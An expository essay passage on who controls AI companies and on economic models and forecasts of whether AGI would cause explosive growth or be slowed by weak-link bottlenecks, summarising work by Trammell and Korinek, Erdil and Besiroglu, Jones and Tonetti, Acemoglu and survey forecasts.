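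Founder control frees a company from some pressure to make money quickly. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected, and he could in principle spend as much on AI safety. But nobody can make him do it, and his successor might not want to.

Investors have become used to this. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so this gap doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better. But the figures do suggest that Anthropic's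 investors gave up their votes on fairly normal terms, and that a company can raise a lot of money without promising investors control.

Anthropic's trust is more unusual, though it resembles an arrangement at The New York Times Company, where the controlling family's shares elect about 70% of the board. But the family owns part of the business, while the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

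Fried and Reiter doubt that one or two companies with guardians can do society much good, because their rivals will take any profitable opportunity they give up. Even at Anthropic, the trust may restrain the founders less than its power over the board suggests. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors by himself if they defy him, but Anthropic's founders would need their employees to agree, if Mowshowitz is right.

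## The case that AGI would multiply economic growth

The disputes over who controls OpenAI and Anthropic matter most if AGI makes the whole economy grow much faster. There are two main reasons to think it could. If machines can do people's work, an economy can build workers as well as tools, and if machines can also do research, they can improve technology so that new machines are cheaper and better. In this debate, "explosive growth" usually means about 30% a year.

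Economic growth has sped up before. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for better farming. That loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries were having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could restore it, with machines taking the place of extra people. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth: technology and output would increase each other, the digital workforce could grow very quickly, and rapid automation could cause a large one-off jump in output. They acknowledge that the data on ancient growth are disputed, so history is better evidence that growth can accelerate than of what causes it to.

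### Workers that can be built

An economy produces things with labour and capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. People can invest part of each year's output in more capital, but labour grows only as fast as the population.

Machines still need people. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so a builder with only one driver gains little from a second excavator. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the elasticity between capital and labour at most at 1 today. Rich countries have therefore had to grow mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year.

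Suppose a robot can do any job, including building robots. It costs $100,000 and produces $100,000 worth of goods a year, and a tenth of all robots wear out each year. If the economy invests a quarter of the robots' output in new robots, it adds 25% to their number each year and loses 10%, so the number grows by 15% a year. This growth can continue without any new inventions. If better engineering halves the price of a robot, the number grows by 40% a year, and further price drops would raise the growth rate again.

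Trammell and Korinek find that growth accelerates radically in this way under almost any standard assumptions, once machines are a good enough substitute for people in production. Robots don't have to get cheaper for this to happen, because if wages keep rising, even a very expensive robot will eventually cost less than a person.

The same process shrinks the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose people earn $20 trillion a year and robots produce another $10 trillion, so the labour share is 67%. If robots' output grows by 15% a year and wages stay the same, the labour share falls to 11% after 20 years. Workers are no poorer, but all of the new income has gone to the owners of the robots.

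### What happens to wages

Workers could receive a tiny share of a far larger economy and still earn more than they do now. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the people already there, wages return to their original level once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups can specialise, and the existing workers' total pay rises, though some may earn less.

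Land changes this, because nobody can build more of it. As robots multiply, each person and robot has less land and fewer natural resources to work with, so an extra worker adds less. The table shows Trammell and Korinek's long-run results when technology mainly improves machines.

| How well robots replace people | Wages if land isn't scarce | Wages if land is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Well, but imperfectly | Rise rapidly | May rise or fall |
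| Perfectly | Stagnate | Fall towards zero |

The labour share falls towards zero in all four cases. Workers can also lose if robots become productive enough to draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive.

Scarce land limits growth much less than scarce labor does. Less than 5% of income today goes to natural resources, and people use energy equal to less than 1/5,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, the long-run growth rate is the rate at which technology improves divided by the share of income that goes to things investment can't build. That share is about two-thirds today, mostly wages, so if technology improves by 1% a year and the population is constant, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. Once machines can do all the work, the share falls to the 5% for land and other resources, and the same technical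 progress produces growth of 20% a year.

### How cheap a digital worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much an AI worker could cost if growth is to exceed 30% a year with no technical progress at all. Their model gives the condition

*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *c* is the cost of building an AI system that does as much as one average American worker, and *s* is the share of output the economy invests. They assume that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity would then cost about $15,000, and investing 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have historically invested about that much.

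The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as many calculations as assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

The cost of robots is a bigger problem, because the $15,000 doesn't include a body. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest about 83% of its output. This is probably too pessimistic, since many jobs need no body and a robot can work all night. But cheap AI alone may not be enough to produce explosive growth, because the economy also depends on physical work such as growing food and building houses.

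### Ideas that help find more ideas

The second main argument for explosive growth is about technology. A new design for a solar panel is useful to every factory at once, so the economy gets more from an idea than from another machine. Growth models often use a single number, *A*, for the level of technology, and a simple equation for how quickly it improves:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

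*R* is the amount of research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes technology improve 68% faster, while doubling the level of technology makes further progress 29% slower. As long as the researchers are human, their number grows slowly and the increasing difficulty of research holds progress back.

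If AI does the research, better technology also means more researchers, because the same money buys more computing power and the same computing power runs more AI systems. Suppose *R* rises in proportion to *A*. When technology doubles, the extra researchers speed progress up by 68% and the harder problems slow it by 29%. On balance, progress is 19% faster. The next doubling therefore takes only 0.84 times as long as the last one. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight and a half. The total for infinitely many doublings is

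1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + 0.59 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 6.3 years.

Economists call this a singularity, and it happens whenever λ is larger than β. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, and if λ is smaller, each takes longer than the last. In the table, λ stays at 0.75 and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| β | Each doubling takes | Time until technology is 1,024 times as good |
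|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 times as long as the last | 5 years |
| 0.75 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 25 years |
| 2.25 | 2.83 times as long as the last | About 18,000 years |

A real economy would run short of energy, materials or useful things to discover before technology became infinite at 6.3 years, and the equation would then stop describing it. A singularity in a model means only that growth keeps accelerating until something the model leaves out limits it. The world could still change beyond recognition before that happens, since technology in the example becomes ten times as good in under three years. But the equation can't predict when the acceleration would end, and if it ended after a single doubling, the effect might be no larger than that of a good year for science.

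### Are ideas getting harder too quickly?

The available data mostly reveal the ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for automated research to produce a singularity by itself. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimate this ratio at about one-third for the whole American economy. At that ratio, which matches the table's bottom row, automating research would raise long-run growth somewhat, but only while the population kept growing.

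Growth could still come in a rapid burst. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months, and at that pace it could run 100 million virtual researchers less than three years later.

The ratio also varies a lot between fields. For semiconductors it is about 5, because chips have improved about five times as fast as their research workforce has grown. That may be too high, since chipmakers have also benefited from discoveries in other industries. The research group Forethought (2025) argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI software. Trammell and Korinek draw on the same work, which finds that the computing power needed for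 a given AI ability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency has improved, so the ratio is above 1. Semiconductors and AI software are also the fields that determine how many virtual researchers there can be.

### When the two arguments combine

Even Bloom's discouraging estimate of one-third for λ/β might be enough for explosive growth if machines can also do the work in factories and offices. Better technology would then raise output, some of that output would pay for more machines, and those machines would do more research and production. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth becomes explosive if λ/β plus the exponent on the inputs that investment can expand is greater than 1. With Bloom's estimate, that exponent has to exceed about 0.68, which means that doubling those inputs must raise output by more than about 60%.

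Doubling capital today raises output by only about 26%, because the number of workers stays the same. If machines could do all the work and only land were fixed, doubling the machines would raise output by about 93%, well above what the model requires. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI likewise expects most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary labour. On this view, the strongest route to explosive growth is for AI to do nearly every kind of job, including research.

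Others think growth could become explosive with far less automation outside AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, help people develop better software, which in turn helps them design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

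Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can therefore do so together. Suppose progress in software offsets 70% of the rising difficulty of software research, and progress in chips does the same for chip research. Each field would slow down on its own. But if progress in each also offsets 40% of the other's rising difficulty, the total offset in each field is 110%, and both accelerate.

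In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% is strikingly low, but fully automating software research is demanding, because an AI system that does nearly all of it and still needs people to choose the experiments doesn't qualify. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if automation advances fast enough, but that doesn't establish that it will. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from a rough calculation that the feedback from AI to AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

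### A one-off jump

Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining reason is that if AI takes over most tasks within a few years, output could rise enormously once, even without lasting feedback, and then go back to growing slowly.

Suppose people still have to do 10% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks replace each other rather poorly. If AI makes the other 90% of tasks almost free, everyone moves to the remaining 10%, which raises output tenfold, and the abundance of the automated tasks raises it another tenfold. An economy that became 100 times as large in 17 years would grow by more than 30% a year on average over that period, even if it stopped growing afterward.

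That calculation assumes practically unlimited AI labour. If AI only increased the effort going into each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument. The calculation also depends heavily on how many tasks are weak links, which hold back the rest of the economy because other tasks can't easily replace them.

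### What could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They rated four very unlikely to block it and the other five unlikely. One of the four is that computers, electricity and cars changed people's lives without raising American growth per person much above 2% a year. They answer that none of those inventions let an economy build more workers. This is a good reason to treat AGI differently, but it applies only to AI that can replace people across most of the economy, and not to a system that just helps accountants work faster, as spreadsheets did.

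Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. Governments could limit the training of large models, or require a person to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. They expect such limits to delay growth but not to hold it down for decades, because a country that gave up AI would lose so much wealth and military power. They point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers defeated both bans. This example is weaker than it looks, because England was trying to keep the machines for itself, whereas a government that wants people to supervise AI in its own hospitals can inspect the hospitals.

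The speed of investment could also limit growth. China's economy grew about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and around 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in its best years, without richer countries to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think that is far-fetched if AI can help build the factories.

Automation could also be slow because some tasks, such as physical work in unpredictable places, are much harder to automate than others. If AI made the economy 10,000 times as large over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. Over 35 years, it would average 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, which would put growth in this example right around the threshold.

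Companies might also hesitate to deploy AI systems they can't trust. If people had to check every important decision, those checks would be tasks that AI hadn't automated, however capable it was. Safety research therefore has an economic value that is easy to overlook, because AI can't replace many workers if people have to supervise it.

If each of the nine obstacles had an independent 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles aren't independent, because if very capable AI turns out to be good at getting around one, it will probably be good at getting around others.

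They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth by the end of the century is "about as likely as not". They call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low, but they also think high confidence is unwarranted, because the argument applies economic models to conditions nobody has observed. That seems a fair reading of their evidence. The models' results are impressively consistent, but many of the models assume that enough machines can do whatever people do, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if their assumptions were independent.

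### Can a million researchers work at once?

In July 2026, Trammell, one of the economists who had set out the theory, challenged part of it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026). He points out that the usual equation lets technology improve at any speed, given enough researchers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

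AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. These constraints limit how many can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes together, can raise that limit, but developing them is itself research.

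The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it only just keeps up with that difficulty, research may speed up but not keep accelerating.

In the earlier example, which had no limit, the number of useful researchers doubled whenever technology did, and the model reached infinity after 6.3 years. If the limit applies from the start and rises by only 74% with each doubling of technology, the model takes about 15 years. If the limit rises by 59%, every doubling takes a year and there is no singularity. Nobody knows which of these numbers is closest to the truth, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same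 well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more stops helping.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) disputes a related assumption, that enough weak researchers are as good as one strong one. A standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model. If that is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't replace a brilliant one, although AI systems may also become brilliant. Trammell agrees that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. AI researchers could get smarter much faster than people do, and developers could eventually make them think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. AI researchers are currently too alike, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might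 have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr".

His objection applies much more to research than to production. Repeating a discovery adds nothing, but a second robot factory can make as many robots as the first. An economy of machines that build machines could therefore grow very quickly even if research never sped up dramatically. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that fit this pattern, with about a 50% chance that AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, about 65% through better chip designs and manufacturing methods alone, and about 80% through producing more chips alone. Producing more chips would probably also be the slowest to get started, because it requires building factories.

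## The case that bottlenecks would slow growth from AGI

Some economists who take AGI seriously still expect growth to speed up only slowly. They point to weak links, the hard-to-replace tasks that hold back total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Nobody has become 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

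### What happens when some tasks become free

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks free, and that these tasks used to account for a share *s* of all costs. If everyone else carries on as before, the economy's output rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies only when σ is below 1. If the tasks become very cheap but not free, output rises by less than the table shows.

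| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% more output | 2% more output | 8% more output |
| 50% | 1.3 times the output | 2 times | 16 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. Most of the gain from automation comes near the end. Making the first half of all tasks free doubles output, and so does going from 98% free to 99%. People who agree about what AI will be able to do next year can still disagree enormously about growth if they assume different values of σ or expect different numbers of tasks to remain unautomated.

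Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the formula to all the work a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making that work free would raise output by just under 20%. This seems very low for what would be one of the largest changes in economic history, and it is low partly because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output in the same model would rise by about 48%, even with no extra machines.

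Nobody has measured σ directly. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ must be lower than that. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computers improved enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have risen as computing got cheaper. This is good evidence about ordinary computers, which can't take over most of a person's job, but weaker evidence about machines that can.

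Other economists use higher values of σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5 and notes that some estimates are above 1, which would mean there are no weak links.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti looked for evidence in American economic history. Their main data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, and they also study farming, computers, cars, retail and software. No official statistics show what fraction of tasks machines perform, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measurement, which they call "heroic", machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

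Jones and Tonetti find that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a company switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that in private business this gap has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Suppose a person and a machine can each do a job for $100. If the person never gets better at it, the machine improves by 3.6% a year, and wages and machine prices stay the same, the machine would do the job for about $49 after 20 years.

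To measure automation's contribution, Jones and Tonetti imagine that after 1950 companies could keep improving their machines but couldn't give them new tasks. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, actually grew by 1.2% a year. Without new automation, at least 87% of that growth disappears. Better machines alone would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have limited output. When they stop automation in 1987 for particular industries, the loss ranges from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in cars.

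The general idea is persuasive, but the 87% is sensitive to its assumptions. If past automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The figure also depends on what counts as automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half.

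### Two scenarios for the future

Jones and Tonetti then add a feedback loop in which automation increases output and research, which lead to further automation, as in the explosive-growth models. Unlike those models, theirs has weak links at every stage of the loop.

They run the model in two ways. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. For each, they try different assumptions about how much work people will always have to do.

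| | Automation continues as before | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
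| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its current rate. Growth looks the same under all three possible endings for about 75 years, so people living through that period couldn't use it to tell which one was coming. Jones's slides for a May talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), use somewhat different numbers, with growth in the faster scenario reaching 13% by 2040.

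The acceleration comes late because people still do the slowest-improving work, and that work limits output until very little of it is left. Jones and Tonetti reduce the strength of the feedback to a single number, which is roughly

Φ = (*h* + *x* / (1 − σ)) / *g*.

In this formula, *h* is how fast people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the economy's current growth rate, about 3%. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes, unless some tasks will always need people. In private business *x* has been about 1.7%, which at σ = 0.3 puts Φ just below 1. In computers *x* has been about 4%, which puts Φ at about 2.

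The slower scenario is therefore almost exactly on the dividing line. With the same pace of automation, Φ passes 1 once σ is above about a third, and at σ = 0.5 it is 1.3. A small change in σ, which nobody has measured directly, determines whether growth settles down or explodes. But the explosion wouldn't be quick, because even with Φ at 2, the model takes about 40 years to eliminate its weak links. The model is thus much better evidence that growth could be slow for the next few decades than that it has a ceiling.

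### Acemoglu's small estimate

In the best-known low forecast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the following decade. He assumed that AI could help with about a fifth of the economy's tasks, that companies would find it worth using for about a quarter of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of doing them by around 15%. AI would then affect just under 5% of all work, and saving 15% on that work would raise TFP by about 0.7% over the decade.

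The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the inputs. If AI became worth using for 30% of work and halved the cost of that work, the same multiplication would give 15%, more than 20 times Acemoglu's estimate. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices in the same year and, Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's assumptions now look like a description of early chatbots. He based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with AI tools that helped people write documents or answer customers. Jones notes in his slides that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and companies now give AI agents whole jobs. Acemoglu's estimate was never about AGI, so it would be a mistake to use it to forecast AGI's effects. It is still a useful warning that a technology can impress everyone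 who tries it and yet affect only a small part of the economy's costs.

### When institutions set the pace

A task can also be a weak link because of how people organise it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that happens more than AI's abilities will.

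Their example is a new drug that takes three years to discover and nine years to test in patients. If AI made discovery instant, patients would get the drug after nine years instead of 12. If regulators and researchers also halved the testing time, patients would get it after four and a half years, so shortening the trials would save more time than making discovery instant.

Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who notice such bottlenecks tend to treat them as fixed, as if clinical trials had to take as long as they do now. They would rather ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could change their procedures. This makes their view quite different from a prediction of slow growth. σ might be fairly stable, but a government can change an approval process in a year if it wants to, although some of the delay in medicine comes from waiting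 for side effects to appear, which a government can't speed up.

The view is hard to test because it doesn't specify how fast institutions change. They may move faster when more is at stake. For example, a drug regulator would face more pressure from patients to rewrite its rules if 500 promising drugs were awaiting approval instead of one. Institutions may also resist harder when AI threatens the people who work in them. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so even a slow transition limited by institutions could end up changing a great deal.

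Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If that gap lasts, choosing research questions and judging results would be bottlenecks in the feedback from research to growth. Results like this go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

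### Objections to the model

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Coey thinks the paper is a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. The model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Optimists expect fast growth because of what AI has learned to do in the past few years, which the model doesn't represent. But optimists often talk about what AI can do without explaining how the rest of the economy would keep up.

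Coey's strongest criticism of the model's structure is that it doesn't let research shift toward bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But companies would have a huge incentive to work on whatever was holding them back. If AI made everything about building a house cheap except the wiring, an inventor who automated the wiring would become very rich. In a model that allowed for this, weak links would disappear sooner, although a large reward doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

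Because Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out a separate feedback loop in which better AI helps people build better AI. In the model, an improvement in AI has to raise output across the economy before it can fund more research. In practice, an AI company can use improved AI in its own research right away.

Coey also suggests changing the model so that people and machines can work together on the same task. Currently, a machine either replaces the worker at a task or does nothing for the worker's skill at it. But a nurse with a good AI assistant may look after more patients, even if no machine could do the nurse's job. This matters most if some work will always need people, because long-run growth then depends entirely on how fast people get better at that work. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.5% a year, based on how slowly people seem to have improved in the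 past. If AI tools raised that to 3%, growth in their most pessimistic scenario would eventually settle at around 3%, which is faster than today.

Another proposal is to add digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines. This would change Jones and Tonetti's model less than it seems to, because its machines already include software and can fully replace people at a task. A digital worker in the model is a machine that is good at many tasks, so the disagreement is about how soon such machines will exist.

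Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model". Davidson and colleagues have already supplied part of what he asks for, because their network model of research includes AI software as a separate field.

### Objections to the inputs

People can also accept the model but reject its inputs, as Coey himself partly does when he objects to using decades of old data to predict how hard it will be to find new ideas. AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries or choose better experiments, and then the old relationship between research spending and progress would no longer hold.

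The biggest disagreement is about how long human work will still be needed. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably be needed for at least several more decades to rewire a renovated building, run a kindergarten class or help someone with dementia through a confused night. Some optimists expect general-purpose robots to match people at physical work by around 2030. If they are right, σ, which measures how badly slow human work holds back everything else, will soon matter much less because little work will still depend on people. Energy or raw materials might become the new bottlenecks, but growth could still pass 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario.

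Optimists can fairly point out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. Older machines did one job each, whereas what a modern AI system learns on one task often helps it with others. If this has broken the historical pattern, data from before the break wouldn't show it. On the other side, Jones cites self-driving cars in his slides. In 2005, driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Similarly, insurers may not cover a robot for use in every building until long after it has rewired one in a demonstration.

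Even if AGI automates the tasks that factories need, measured growth could stay fairly low if people go on paying for human nurses, teachers and athletes. Those services would take up a growing share of spending as everything else got cheaper, even if material goods became almost free.

The later paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the inputs. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an interest in the subject, published it in September 2026. In the paper's extreme scenario, with σ = 0.5, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In the modest scenario, which uses the same equations, GDP is only 1.6% higher, a little above Acemoglu's estimate. Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with the slow growth paths, so someone can believe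 in weak links and still consider very fast growth possible.

Even the extreme scenario leaves out rapid advances in robots. Most of the increase in growth comes from AI doing existing work, and very little comes from faster research. The authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they can't say whether AI will be doing half of cognitive work by 2030, though that is easier to check than a forecast for 2100.

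### Harm can arrive before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms. If every task matters, improving one helps only a little, but breaking one can greatly reduce output. Suppose a task accounts for 2% of costs in the same formula, with σ at 0.5. Making it free raises total output by 2%. Cutting it to a tenth of its normal level lowers total output by 15%, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by 66%.

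Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. It might add little to growth while people still had to do most other work, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Defenders could use the same AI to find and fix the weaknesses first, so the danger depends on their being slower than attackers.

In his slides, Jones roughly estimates what preventing such harm is worth. American policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones says the estimate is incomplete because it ignores how well the spending would work, but he still thinks spending $100 billion a year on safety in the United States is easy to justify. He also notes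 that AI companies don't bear the full risk they impose on others.

This weakens the idea that slow growth would make the ownership of AGI a minor issue. If Jones is right, the public could face the worst risks from a company's AI years before the economy as a whole became much richer from it.

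## What forecasts and economic data show about AI and growth

The explosive-growth and weak-link models differ mainly in their assumptions about inputs that nobody has measured. Forecasts and economic data are a partial check on these models. Most economists expect AI to improve a lot and growth to rise only a little, and the data so far fit that expectation. But the data would probably look much the same if explosive growth were ten years away.

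### What five groups expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. Most of the results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

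Participants first gave probabilities for three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47% |
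| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Companies might still be slow to use AI. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario, which is roughly AGI, a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

Participants then forecast the economy based on their own views about AI, and again assuming that each of the three scenarios came true. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050 under their own views and under the rapid AI scenario. Growth figures are averages for 2045 to 2049.

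| | Growth, own view | Growth, rapid AI | Adults in the labour force, own view | Adults in the labour force, rapid AI | Wealth of richest 10%, own view | Wealth of richest 10%, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% | 75% | 80% |

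For comparison, recent growth was about 2.4%, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023. Every group expected growth of 2.4% or 2.5% through 2030 based on its own view of AI progress, and between 3.3% and 3.7% if progress was rapid. Even the economists' ordinary forecast is fairly optimistic, since eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with were around 2%.

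Still, no group's median is near 30%. The economists think that machines that can outdo people at most work would add about one percentage point to growth. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and personal computers, and they also mention ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They aren't very sure of this, and their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7% if AI advances rapidly.

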